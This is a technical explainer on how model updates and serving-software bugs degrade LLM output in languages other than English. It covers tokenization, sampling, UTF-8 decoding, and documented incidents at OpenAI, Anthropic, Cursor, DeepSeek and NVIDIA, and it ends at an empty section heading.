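# How model updates degrade AI systems in languages other than English, and why it is noticed late

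## What a regression in one language is, and how models write in many languages

A large language model is a program that writes text by working out, one small piece at a time, what should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and some models now support more than a hundred languages. Developers often change these products by swapping in a new version of the model, training the old one further, or rewriting the software that runs it. A change that doesn't harm the product's performance in English can still make it worse in Thai, Korean or German.

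Software engineers call this kind of damage a regression: a behaviour that was acceptable before a change and is worse after it. Researchers on language-processing models had borrowed the word by 2021, when the experiments in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) turned up regressions across text-classification tasks, even after very slight changes to training. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count regressions one question at a time. Their unit is the "negative flip", a question that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong, and their rate is

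negative flip rate = Pr(new model wrong | old model right).

In one example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 correctly names the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, answers "howler monkey". A model's average score can rise despite such errors. Suppose the old model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the update fixes 15 wrong answers but breaks 10 right ones. The new model scores 75, even though one in seven of the previously correct answers is now wrong. The ten broken answers could all be in one language, such as Thai.

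A model can answer poorly in Thai without having regressed. Many models have always been worse in Thai than in English, for reasons that include less training text and, as *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) argues, writing systems that computers encode less efficiently. A lasting difference that no recent change caused is a standing language gap. Distinguishing a regression from a standing gap requires comparing the model's performance in the same language before and after a change.

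In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), Marchisio, Ko and colleagues published figures that allow such a comparison for two successive Meta models. They prompted each model in 15 languages, ran a language-identification program over every line of every reply, and counted the replies in which all lines were in the user's language.

| Language of prompt | Llama 2 70B (% of replies) | Llama 3 70B (% of replies) |
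|---|---|---|
| English | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| German | 59.0 | 31.0 |
| Indonesian | 62.0 | 21.0 |
| Arabic | 0.3 | 21.7 |
| Korean | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of 15 languages | 48.3 | 46.0 |

German and Indonesian regressed. Korean has the worst scores in the table, but its failure is a standing gap, since neither model produced a single reply wholly in Korean. Arabic started almost as low and improved. Anyone who had tested only Llama 3 would have found poor scores in all four languages and could not have told which ones had regressed. The average fell by only 2.3 points, even though German fell by 28.

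One can quibble over whether 59% was ever "acceptable", but at least 28 of the 100 German prompts went from a German reply to something else, far too many for luck. The cause is harder to establish, since Llama 3 brought new training and a new way of cutting up text at the same time. (Meta's next release, Llama 3.1, scored 100 in both German and Korean.)

### From a sentence to tokens

A change can affect one language but not another within a single model because of how the model handles text. The café order "A coffee, please" and its Korean equivalent, 커피 주세요, illustrate this.

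Computers store both orders as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, most Cyrillic, Arabic and Hebrew letters take two, and Thai, Chinese and Korean characters take three (Kim and Jung, 2026, *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*). The two orders happen to be 16 bytes each.

They differ at the next step, when text is cut into tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes. It can be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens and joins tokens back into text. It can use only the tokens on a fixed list, called the vocabulary. Most developers build that list by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with the 256 possible bytes. It finds the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, adds that pair to the list as a new token,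 and repeats this many thousands of times.

Frequent English words get their own tokens early on. The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer gives each word and punctuation mark in a simple English request its own token. By that pattern, "A coffee, please" would be four tokens.

The number of tokens in the Korean order depends on how much Korean was in the sample. A vocabulary rich in Korean might need two or three tokens, one without any Korean would need 16, and most fall somewhere between. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate entries for 11,172 Korean syllables, and vocabularies tend to leave out the rarer ones.

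In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 540 MB of public text through three recent tokenizers. They list 피, the second syllable of the Korean word for coffee, among the syllables missing from the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Unless the whole word has its own token, the tokenizer has to split 피 into pieces, at worst into its three bytes (ED, 94 and BC in hexadecimal).

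A model that writes a character in pieces can misspell the character itself. The syllable 플, also missing from the same vocabulary, consists of the bytes ED, 94 and 8C, and shares the first two with 피. A model writing 커피 (coffee) can therefore write 커플 (a couple) by getting only the last byte wrong. If the next token cannot complete the character, the reader sees a diamond with a question mark, the symbol for broken text. An English letter is a single byte, so it cannot be split this way.

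How often a tokenizer falls back on loose bytes depends at least as much on its vocabulary as on the language. Zhang and colleagues found that such bytes make up 0.06% of the tokens in Thai text with Qwen3.8's tokenizer and 13% with that of another Chinese model, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. Across the three tokenizers, the share ranges from 1.3% to 3.5% for Korean and from 45% to 89% for Amharic, an Ethiopian language. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) gives a European example, the Ukrainian letter ґ, which can take two single-byte tokens in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

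Byte-pair encoding also ignores character boundaries, so it can produce tokens that join a whole character to a fragment of the next. *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (Land and Arnett, 2025) reports that, under one common set of splitting rules, 42,831 of the 64,000 tokens in a vocabulary built from Thai text were of this mixed kind. Many Thai characters share their first two bytes, and the procedure repeatedly merged those bytes with whatever came before them. This is an extreme case (GPT-4o's vocabulary has 874 such tokens), but Land and Arnett warn that mixed tokens risk producing invalid text and may get too little training.

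As a result, the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others. With a small experimental tokenizer that Kim and Jung trained on six languages, the same five sentences took 226 tokens in English, 260 in Korean and 482 in Thai. A model generates each token in a separate step, so text that takes more tokens gives it more chances to make a mistake.

### From scores to a word on the screen

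Given the tokens so far, the model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state *h*, which summarises what should come next. It also stores a list of the same length, *e*ᵢ, for every token *i* in the vocabulary. The token's score is the product of the two, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, break down as

scoreᵢ = *h* · *e*ᵢ = ‖*h*‖ × ‖*e*ᵢ‖ × cos(*h*, *e*ᵢ),

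that is, the length of one list times the length of the other times how closely they point the same way. The software converts scores into probabilities, each proportional to the number e (about 2.718) raised to the score. It then discards the unlikely tokens. A "top-k" rule keeps the *k* best; a "top-p" rule keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. From what remains it draws one token at random, adds it to the text and starts again. The tokenizer turns the drawn tokens back into bytes, and the bytes into characters.

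A model uses one vocabulary for all languages. Qwen3's has 151,936 tokens, of which 94,666 are in Latin script (the writing system of English, German and Vietnamese, among others), 27,658 are Chinese or Japanese, and 10,355 are symbols. The remaining 19,257 cover every other script, including Korean, Thai, Arabic and Cyrillic. The model scores every token at every step, whatever language the conversation is in. When it confirms the Korean order, the Chinese word for coffee, 咖啡, is also a candidate. No rule excludes that word, but its score should be low.

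Small errors in the scores matter because of the cut-off. Suppose the Korean token scores 10, the Chinese one 7, and everything else is negligible. The Korean token then has a probability of 95.3%, so with top-p set at 0.95 it is the only token kept, and the Chinese word cannot appear. If a fault adds 2 to the Chinese score, the Korean token's probability falls to 73%. The cut-off now admits both tokens, and 27% of replies will have 咖啡 in the middle of a Korean sentence.

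Measurements on Qwen3-8B, a small model, fit this picture reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues used a translation test to examine the steps where a token from the wrong language was a plausible choice for the model. A token in the right language was among the top three candidates 99% of the time. But the wrong-language token ranked first in 57% of cases, so always taking the top-scoring token would not fix the problem.

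They also found that tokens from languages with plenty of training text tend to have longer lists *e*ᵢ, which can raise their scores regardless of context. Of the Chinese and Japanese tokens, 10.7% had lists among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens from the smaller scripts. They say this explains only some of the errors. Models also mix up English and Chinese, whose tokens both have long lists.

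Stray text, like that 咖啡, is characters or words in a language that neither the prompt nor the task calls for. Language confusion is a wider term for any failure to answer in the expected language. Marchisio and colleagues classify it by whether it affects a word, a line or the whole reply. A fluent English answer to a Korean question is language confusion, even though nothing inside the answer looks out of place. Some mixing of languages is legitimate and counts as neither stray text nor language confusion. Koreans write "Python" and "iPhone" in Latin letters, and a language lesson has to quote the language it teaches, so a crude filter on foreign characters raises false alarms.

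The leading models of 2025 occasionally produced stray text. In translations into languages that do not use the Latin script, Zhang and colleagues found misplaced Latin letters in 0.67% of replies from GPT-5-Chat, 0.35% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.07% from the largest Qwen3 model they tested. Newer models have since replaced all three. The study measured each model only once, so it cannot show whether any of them had regressed.

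### Where a change can enter

A change can reach the user's text through the tokenizer, through fine-tuning or through the serving software.

A new tokenizer splits text differently, and the change may not affect English at all. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) explains that some older tokenizers split Thai words at their vowel signs, which Unicode does not class as letters. Land and Arnett compared GPT-4's splitting rules with GPT-4o's on otherwise identical tokenizers. Thai took 0.43 tokens per character with the older rules and 0.32 with the newer ones, while English took 0.215 with both. Switching from the newer rules to the older would make Thai text a third longer in tokens and leave English unchanged. Real updates have mostly reduced token counts in other languages. By the University of New Mexico's count, a Russian request that took 28 tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer takes 14 with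 GPT-5's, while the English version takes 13 with either. Token counts don't measure quality, but a model has to learn to use the tokens its tokenizer produces.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, on examples or by reward, to change its behaviour. It adjusts numbers that all languages share, so training on English examples can change the scores of Korean tokens too. It can also have a large effect on which language the model replies in. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025), the small Llama3-8B often lapsed into English, while a version with multilingual fine-tuning hardly ever did. Developers may also quantize the finished model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save money. This shifts the scores slightly too.

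The serving software is everything between the trained model and the user: hardware-specific code, sampling, decoding tokens into text, routing requests and handling tools. A fault in this software can spoil a good model's output. In February 2024, a bug in the step where ChatGPT picks token numbers made it produce nonsense, according to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024).

### Two symptoms that look alike from a distance

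Reports of trouble with "other languages" often conflate two different problems. One is foreign characters in an English reply. In August 2025, a server misconfiguration disrupted token generation in Anthropic's Claude, and some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply (InfoQ, 2025). Any English reader can see this error, and a few lines of code can detect it, since Thai and Latin letters occupy separate ranges in Unicode.

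The other symptom is a worse reply in another language. The reply may contain stray text, or it may be entirely in Korean but have become vaguer, clumsier or false. An engineer who does not read Korean cannot tell from a log whether 커피 ("coffee") or 커플 ("couple") is the right word, and a check on character ranges passes both. Only someone who reads the language, or a test in that language, will catch the mistake.

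Thai letters in English answers and worse answers in Thai are not good evidence of each other. The stray letters show that the model produced a Thai token where it should not have, but not whether its answers to Thai users got worse. A model can also lose accuracy in Thai without ever putting a Thai letter into an English sentence.

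## Incident reports: faults in the software that runs the model

A change to the serving software does not alter the model's weights. If replies get worse after the change and recover when the developer undoes it, the cause is fairly clear. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly explained three such faults, with examples from English conversations. Faults that affect other languages but not English are documented mostly in forum threads, only some of which the developer answered.

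### Wrong arithmetic in ChatGPT, February 2024

On 20 February 2024, OpenAI changed ChatGPT in what it described as an optimization to the user experience. The change introduced a bug involving kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs). OpenAI reported that on certain GPU configurations the kernels returned wrong results and the model chose "slightly wrong numbers" for its tokens.

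The word "slightly" understates the error, because a token's number is only its place in the vocabulary, and the next number can belong to an unrelated word from another language. OpenAI didn't specify whether the kernels corrupted the scores or the random draw that follows them, but either fault could have turned a sensible sentence into nonsense.

*ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users* (Griffin, 2024) described long, rambling replies and unprompted "Spanglish". Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind* (2024) reprinted one such reply, sent to the user Sean McGuire. It contained the phrase "the cogs en la tecla might get a bit whimsical" and a promise to be clear "como l'eau", mixing Spanish and French. It ended with "Happy listening!" repeated many times.

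OpenAI did not publish the number of people affected or a breakdown by language, so outsiders cannot tell whether Spanish conversations fared better or worse than English ones. Reports of odd replies revealed the fault without a multilingual test. The company opened an incident at 23:40 UTC and identified the problem seven minutes later. It rolled out a fix and declared ChatGPT normal at 07:14 the next morning, though Gizmodo puts the recovery nine hours later.

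### Improbable tokens in Claude, August to September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs. On 25 August 2025 it put a faulty configuration on the TPU servers behind its own API, the interface through which other programs use the model. The company explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that a speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Someone who asked a question in English could see the Thai greeting สวัสดี in the middle of the answer. Other replies contained Chinese characters, or code with obvious syntax errors.

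Foreign words and broken code can share a cause because Thai syllables and closing brackets compete in the same list of scores.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) dates the fault to 25 to 28 August for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and to 25 August to 2 September for Sonnet 4. The fault did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms. Their output is a useful accidental control because it came from the same models on the same days.

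Anthropic wrote of "a small subset of users" and gave no percentage. The larger figures in the same postmortem, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour and about 30% of Claude Code users, are for a routing error that sent requests to the wrong kind of server. A compiler bug also disturbed the top-k step for Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Both this bug and the TPU misconfiguration interfered with the choice of tokens, but Anthropic treated them as separate faults.

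The company's evaluations missed the damage. In an explanation quoted in Simon Willison's blog post *Anthropic*, the company said this was partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A reply with one Thai word in the middle would get full credit on a test that marks only the final answer. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback.

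Anthropic thanked users in its status log entry *Model output quality* (2025) for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. But the two faults in that entry match the routing and compiler problems in date and model, so it is not clear who first noticed the Thai letters. Anthropic rolled back the TPU change on 2 September and added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These tests can catch stray Thai letters, but not a decline in the quality of answers written in Thai.

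### A language switch in Codex, autumn 2025

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a program that reads and edits a user's code. Public complaints about its quality increased after OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, a new model for it, on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports that the investigation that followed found no single large cause, but did find a bug in constrained sampling, a technique that limits which tokens may come next.

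The bug made some answers change language in mid-sentence or between sentences. In the team's example, Codex explains in English where a program calls a certain function, then gives its recommendation in Korean, leaving the function names in English. In fluent, relevant Korean, it advises the user to make the data-loading script call another command directly if they remove the function. Unlike ChatGPT's word salad of 2024, the answer stays coherent and only the language changes, but a user who doesn't read Korean would miss its most useful sentence.

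Tibo's team said the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. They did not break that figure down by language or say when the bug entered the software.

**How a restriction can change the language.** Constrained sampling is useful when another program has to read the model's output. That program may accept only valid JSON, for example, a format that arranges data with quotes, commas and braces. Before each draw, a checker works out the set *A* of tokens that the rules allow, and the software removes the rest. The probability of an allowed token *t* becomes

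p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all tokens u in *A*).

The division makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1, however small they were. Suppose the model gives 97% to a token that the checker forbids, and 0.2% and 0.1% to the only two tokens it allows. After the division, those two have probabilities of 67% and 33%, so the model has to continue from a token that originally had a probability of 0.2% or less.

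That need not be a problem if the rules match what the model was going to write anyway, but it becomes one when they accidentally forbid a harmless token. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) gives an example. A vocabulary can have tokens that combine a space with an opening quotation mark. A naive checker that accepts only one element of the JSON grammar at a time will reject such a token, even though its text is valid. The model then writes something else, such as a tab followed by a quotation mark. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but the model now has to continue from a sequence of tokens that was rare in its training data. Researchers call such a sequence "out of distribution", the same phrase the Codex team used for what their bug produced.

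Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured how output constraints affect Mistral 7B, a small model, on school mathematics problems with answers in JSON. The model solved 41.5% of the problems without constraints, 30.8% with naive constraints, and 41.8% with a checker that never blocks valid output the model would have produced by itself. The drop of almost 11 points therefore came from the badly fitted constraints, not from the JSON format.

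They also compared perplexities. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of ln p(each token given those before it)),

which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model faced at each step. One free answer had a perplexity of 4.17. Versions in which a template forced part of the wording had perplexities of 24.5 to 26.75.

A single forced token can disrupt the rest of a model's output. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes models writing TypeScript code under a checker that blocked calls to functions defined later in the file. When a model was about to call its own isPalindrome function, the checker pushed it to the built-in isNaN instead. In some cases the model then repeated the same token or sequence until it ran out of time or space.

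None of these experiments counted language switches, and Tibo's team did not explain why this bug led to Korean. The cause was probably a change in the token scores. After ordinary English text, Korean tokens score too low to pass the usual cut-off, but a sequence that the model has hardly seen gives English less support, so a Korean token may pass. That token then becomes part of the context for the next step, and because Korean text mostly continues in Korean, the switch tends to last.

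An odd token sequence does not always degrade performance, though. The Codex team also found that the software had been adding two extra newline characters around the list of tools it sends to the model, and concluded that this had no effect.

The team had seen no immediate evidence of a problem in their own use of Codex or in the product's headline metrics. They rebuilt the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware involved, and were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Other engineers spent a week proposing causes and checking them one at a time. They found the sampling bug first and only later confirmed that it explained the reports of language switching. When the team published its report on 31 October, a fix was due to go out over the next couple of days. The finding covers language switches in final answers, but not the Chinese gambling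 phrases in Codex's output that a forum user, Ryan_Rosztoczy1, reported in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*

### How half a character becomes a replacement sign

Some serving faults cannot affect plain English. They occur where software turns bytes into characters. The Korean coffee order from the previous section, 커피 주세요, illustrates how this happens.

The syllable 피 is encoded as three bytes, ED 94 BC. The first byte marks the start of a three-byte character, and the next two must fall between 80 and BF. Many products display a reply while the model is still generating it, so the bytes arrive in pieces. If the tokenizer has split 피, a piece may end after ED 94.

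| Piece | Bytes | Software that waits for the rest | Software that treats each piece as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EC BB A4 ED 94 | 커 (holds back ED 94) | 커, then a replacement sign |
| 2 | BC 20 EC A3 BC | 피, a space, 주 | a replacement sign, a space, 주 |

In the careless version, the decoder (the part of the software that turns bytes into text) treats ED 94, the start of a character, and BC, its end, as two separate incomplete characters. It substitutes the replacement sign, a diamond with a question mark, for each of them, so the customer reads 커, two diamonds and 주세요. The sign is a character with its own bytes (EF BF BD), which overwrite the original ones, so changing the font or copying the text into another program won't bring 피 back.

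A decoder can safely work piece by piece only if, for any two consecutive pieces *a* and *b*,

decode(a followed by b) = decode(a) followed by decode(b).

This always holds for unaccented English letters and ordinary punctuation, which take one byte each. The 16 bytes of "A coffee, please" offer 15 places to cut, all of them safe. The Korean order is just as long, but 10 of its 15 cuts fall inside a syllable. An engineer could cut the English order at every possible point, run the test a million times and never see a replacement sign. (English text with curly quotation marks, an emoji or the é of "café" could trigger the fault, since those characters take more than one byte.)

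A model can also leave a character incomplete without any fault in the serving software. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) proves that this can happen with any vocabulary that has tokens for incomplete characters. The software must then fail, drop the bad bytes or replace them. If it replaces them, the reader sees the same diamond as before. Telling the model's error from a decoding fault requires the original token numbers, which users rarely have.

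### Replacement signs in Cursor and on an NVIDIA route

In April 2026, users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, began to see diamond symbols in replies from Composer, Cursor's own family of models. The thread *Korean characters broken (encoding issue) in Composer/Agent* (2026) collects reports in Korean, Japanese and Chinese. A Chinese-speaking user noted that the English in the same conversation was fine.

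One user reported in *Composer 2 Fast* (2026) that, on the same machine, Korean broke with the model of that name but was correct with plain Composer 2. Other users had trouble with both models. In *Cursor-agent CLI* (2026), a user showed that the diamonds were already in the raw data that Cursor's command-line program received, so the font and the screen did not cause them.

Cursor's staff confirmed a "known server-side issue" in which the service could route requests through certain models that did not handle non-Latin text correctly. They did not say what was wrong with those models, or whether the fault lay in the decoding or in the models' choice of tokens. One user blamed version 3.0.16 of the editor because the trouble had begun right after that update. That version cannot be the only cause, because another user had reported garbled text in version 3.0.13 and the command-line program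 showed the same damage.

The staff's list of affected languages includes Vietnamese, which uses the Latin script but has accented letters that take two or three bytes each. The fault depends on whether a character fits into one byte, not on whether its script is Latin.

Staff recommended choosing another model by hand until a fix arrived. A user of version 3.1.10 reported that chat had improved but Korean text still broke when the agent wrote files. In version 3.1.14, according to the same thread, the agent had started writing small Python programs to save a Korean document without using Cursor's file-writing tool.

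There is less evidence for a fault in NVIDIA's serving software, NIM. It can run Inkling, a large model from Thinking Machines that NVIDIA (2026) lists as released on 15 July 2026. In the forum post *Critical UTF-8 Corruption Issue*, a user reported that when Inkling ran on NIM, its Chinese prose of about 1,500 characters contained scattered replacement characters. The same Chinese character could be correct early in a text and corrupted later. With the same prompt and settings, the user got clean text from Inkling's direct service and from other models on NIM.

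The post offers five possible causes, all of them guesses, and the thread shows no reply from NVIDIA. Some of the guesses fit the symptoms better than others:

- A wrong language setting on the server should damage every Chinese character, not a few.
- A cut between two pieces of a streamed reply is possible, but the fault also appeared with streaming turned off. The server would have to be decoding in pieces internally.
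- The user's examples show one diamond for each missing character. Under the usual decoding rules, a complete character cut in two leaves at least two diamonds. A single one suggests that a byte was missing or wrong.

The user was also sure that the model itself was sound, because the direct service worked, but that evidence is not quite enough. NVIDIA's documentation links to a version of Inkling in NVFP4, a format that stores numbers in four bits. If the NIM route ran that version and the direct service did not, the model might have been choosing wrong bytes. Nothing in the post indicates that the user checked which version each service ran.

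### Reading bytes with the wrong table

Software can also damage text when every byte arrives intact. Before UTF-8 became standard, computers in different countries used different tables to match bytes with characters, and Windows still uses some of them. Nearly all of these tables use the same bytes for the unaccented English letters but differ on other characters. The Turkish letter ö is stored as the two bytes C3 B6 in UTF-8, and software that reads them with the old Western European table shows Ã¶ instead. Programmers call the result mojibake, after the Japanese word for garbled characters.

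A coding agent is especially exposed to this because it reads files and runs commands through other programs on the user's computer. Cursor's staff confirmed one such fault in *Garbled characters appear in the return values of the command-line tool* (2026). On Chinese Windows, commands return text in an encoding called GBK, but Cursor read it as UTF-8. The character 中, for example, is stored in GBK as the bytes D6 D0, and the decoder fails at once because D0 cannot follow D6 in UTF-8. Staff suggested switching the command line to UTF-8 at the start of each command.

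In *Incorrect Cyrillic rendering in Codex Agent on Windows*, users traced broken Russian and Polish text to a similar cause. Codex was running PowerShell 5.1, an old Windows command program that does not use UTF-8 by default, even on a computer that had the newer version 7. One user stopped the damage by forcing UTF-8 in PowerShell's settings.

A change to the Codex code supports their diagnosis. *feat(windows) start powershell in utf-8 mode (#7902)* added an option to force UTF-8 in PowerShell, particularly version 5. The option was experimental and switched off at first. The new tests use the words "naïve café", which can reveal this fault, whereas an all-English phrase would have passed with or without the fix.

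Garbled text can also stop the agent from editing files. To make an edit, Codex quotes a few existing lines so that the software can find the right place in the file. In *Codex on Windows*, a user reported that Codex had read Turkish lines as mojibake. The lines it quoted therefore didn't match the file, and the edit failed with a message about missing lines. Someone who saw only that message might conclude that the model was bad at editing code.

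Other Codex complaints have no confirmed cause. In *Codex converting non-English strings to gibberish*, a user reported keeping backup copies of files to paste the original strings back. Another user posted Codex's own explanation, which was that the fault came from how its editing tool handled quotation marks. This is weak evidence, because a model cannot reliably observe the software around it. Someone replied that they would look into the problem and asked for error messages.

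In the forum thread *Gemini API*, a developer whose application had worked for a year reported that Turkish replies from Google's Gemini now contained Chinese characters. The word *bagajı* ("baggage") had become *bagaj谋*. UTF-8 text had probably been read as GBK, a Chinese encoding, because the bytes C4 B1 represent the Turkish letter ı in UTF-8 and 谋 in GBK. A program that counts Chinese characters would still label this as stray text. The developer suspected Google's servers and another user suspected the format of the request, but nobody in the thread confirmed either. The model may also have learned the garbled spelling from web pages with the same fault.

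## Incident reports: stray text and odd phrases after a model release

A developer learns less about the cause of a fault by undoing the last change when that change was a new model, because a release can alter the training data, the fine-tuning and the vocabulary all at once. Developers have explained the faults below only partly or not at all, and most of the evidence comes from users.

### The character 极 in DeepSeek's code

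The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.1 model in August 2025. Programmers soon found the Chinese character 极 ("extreme") in code and text where it did not belong. In the Cursor forum thread *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a user reported that when they asked the model to add functions to existing files, the character often appeared in the file path. A stray character does more harm there than in a chat, because it directs the program to a file that does not exist. The user rated Cursor "unusable" with this model.

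On V3.1's discussion page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, another user started a thread to ask whether people had noticed the "极" and "extreme" problem. A second thread is about garbled output in complex tool calls.

The text-decoding faults of the previous section cannot explain this one. A file path in plain English contains only bytes from 00 to 7F. The character 极 has at least one higher byte in UTF-8 (E6 9E 81), in GBK (BC AB) and in UTF-16 (67 81), another common encoding. Reading English bytes with the wrong one of these encodings therefore cannot produce 极. Either the model gave the character too high a score, or something went wrong between the scores and the choice of token.

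alexchenyu's *Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ* describes 极 appearing in English output from a quantized (compressed) copy of R1-0528, an earlier DeepSeek model. The user suspected that quantization had caused a mismatch between the model and its tokenizer, so that a token such as "St" came out as 极. But a fixed mismatch should affect every "St" at any prompt length, whereas this fault was intermittent and the user described it with prompts of more than 50,000 tokens. Small errors in the scores the model assigns to tokens would fit that pattern better, and quantization could be one cause of such errors.

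The report also casts doubt on whether the fault was new in V3.1. If R1-0528 already had it, V3.1 may only have made it more frequent. Stray Chinese in general was not new. In *Diamonds in the rough* (2025), researchers asked three models for feedback on game ideas, and DeepSeek-R1 inserted Chinese characters mid-sentence in 3 of 30 replies. With so few replies, the true rate could be from about 2% to 27%. Nobody seems to have run the same prompts through V3.1 and its predecessor, so it is unclear whether 极 was a regression.

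DeepSeek released an update, V3.1-Terminus, in September 2025. Its release note lists two improvements made in response to user reports, one of which is fewer cases of mixed Chinese and English and of "occasional abnormal characters". DeepSeek does not mention 极 in the note, give a cause or state how often the fault occurred before or after the update. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V3.1 Terminus model with improved stability* (2025) described a reduction, as DeepSeek did, but The Decoder's *Deepseek's hybrid reasoning model V3.1-Terminus delivers higher scores on tool-based agent tasks* reported that the update eliminates such errors.

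V3.1 stores some of its numbers with scale factors that are supposed to be exact powers of two. A user pointed out in a thread on the Hugging Face page that the factors in one part of the network do not fit this format, and DeepSeek acknowledges in the note that Terminus has the same defect. If Terminus kept the defect and still produced fewer stray characters, the defect was probably not their main cause.

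The better model did not reach everyone at once, because each company that hosts a downloadable model decides when to replace it. People using "DeepSeek" in two products may therefore be using different versions. The Cursor user had heard that Terminus fixed the bug but was still waiting for Cursor to offer it. Cursor's staff asked the user to try a newer version of the editor, and the thread closed without a reply.

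Terminus, which was meant to fix a language problem, may also have introduced a regression. DeepSeek's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 30.0 to 38.5, but its score on the Chinese version fell from 49.2 to 45.0. DeepSeek had also changed the search agent's tools and instructions, and it gave no margin of error, so the drop is weak evidence that the model itself got worse. Still, the note says that the update maintains the original capabilities, while its own table shows the lower score on the Chinese test.

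### Lottery advertisements in place of tool calls

In 2026, users of several OpenAI models began to find Chinese gambling advertisements in the models' output. The phrase 天天中彩票, roughly "win the lottery every day", recurs in reports about different models. The text usually appeared where the model should have called a tool (asked another program to do something, such as edit a file).

To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name, the word "json" and then the details of the request. The serving software normally intercepts this text and runs the tool, so the user does not see the text. In the faulty output, a lottery phrase appears between the tool's name and "json". The software often fails to recognise the request and shows it to the user as part of the answer.

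| Product or model | What the model was doing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Asking for today's date | Lottery text and the request appeared at the end of a Japanese answer |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | Calling a tool named "create_hypothesis" | Chinese and Thai text, then the tool's name repeated until the user restarted the server |
| GPT-5.4, through the API | Updating an insurance record | Gambling text appeared and the tool did not run |
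| Codex scheduled tasks, model not named | Reporting on progress | A normal report, followed by internal-looking data and unrelated Chinese words |

The first two cases come from a thread that Ryan_Rosztoczy1 started after seeing gambling text in Codex's messages and code. One log in the thread is dated 20 February 2026. The third case is from *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*. One customer there wrote that the problem had begun the previous week with no change on their side, and another said it was affecting clients. The fourth is from *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*. Someone replied to that post that Google's Gemini and other companies' models had the same problem, but gave no examples. In October, Pinheiro (2026) summarized such reports in *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* and cautioned that they do not establish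 a common cause or a coordinated attack.

The February log is the most informative. The user works mainly in Japanese, and the model wrote a sensible test plan in Japanese and asked whether it was all right. The model then produced some stray symbols, followed by the name of a tool, an Armenian word that means "commentary", the lottery phrase and a valid command for printing the date.

The Armenian word is odd in an advertisement. Ryan_Rosztoczy1's output has the English word "Commentary" beside a tool's name, apparently as a label the software uses to route the text, and it also has the Telugu word for "comment" with the English ending "-ary" attached. The model seems to have slipped into other languages while writing a routing label, which makes a deliberately planted advertisement less likely. Some of the Thai text in these reports also makes that less likely, because alongside "free money"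 it includes "read the full text", a phrase from ordinary web pages.

The user who posted the February log said that Chinese appeared only in long conversations. The log does not fully support this, because the faulty step had 37,759 tokens of input, about 15% of the model's limit of 258,400. The user also ran the same task with the previous Codex model, 5.2, and got no Chinese, but one clean run is weak evidence when a fault is intermittent. GPT-5.2-Chat, a related model, also had the fault.

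*Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a second post about the GPT-5.2-Chat case, describes a program with two unusual settings. One set the maximum number of tool calls to zero, although the program was asking the model to call a tool. The other switched off parallel tool calls, which let the model call several tools at once. After removing both settings, the user could no longer reproduce the fault. The customer with the insurance records had also switched off parallel tool calls.

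If such settings work by blocking certain tokens, they could make the model produce improbable text, as the constrained-sampling bug in Codex did in autumn 2025. OpenAI has not said that they work this way, and the other reports do not mention these settings.

**Explanations from users.** One forum member suspected damaged Unicode, but damaged text rarely comes out as correctly written Chinese, let alone as the same lottery slogan for different customers. The GPT-5.2-Chat user considered a security breach but had found no sign of unauthorised access, no Chinese in the model's instructions and no web search that could have supplied the text. A Chinese user thought that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on polluted data. According to this user, online lotteries are illegal in mainland China, and their operators flood the web with such phrases as advertising.

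OpenAI's support account asked what the characters were, how to reproduce the fault, and whether other models were affected. Later it asked whether the problem was still happening and asked for the IDs of affected requests. It did not give a cause or announce a fix in the thread.

### Gambling phrases in GPT's vocabulary

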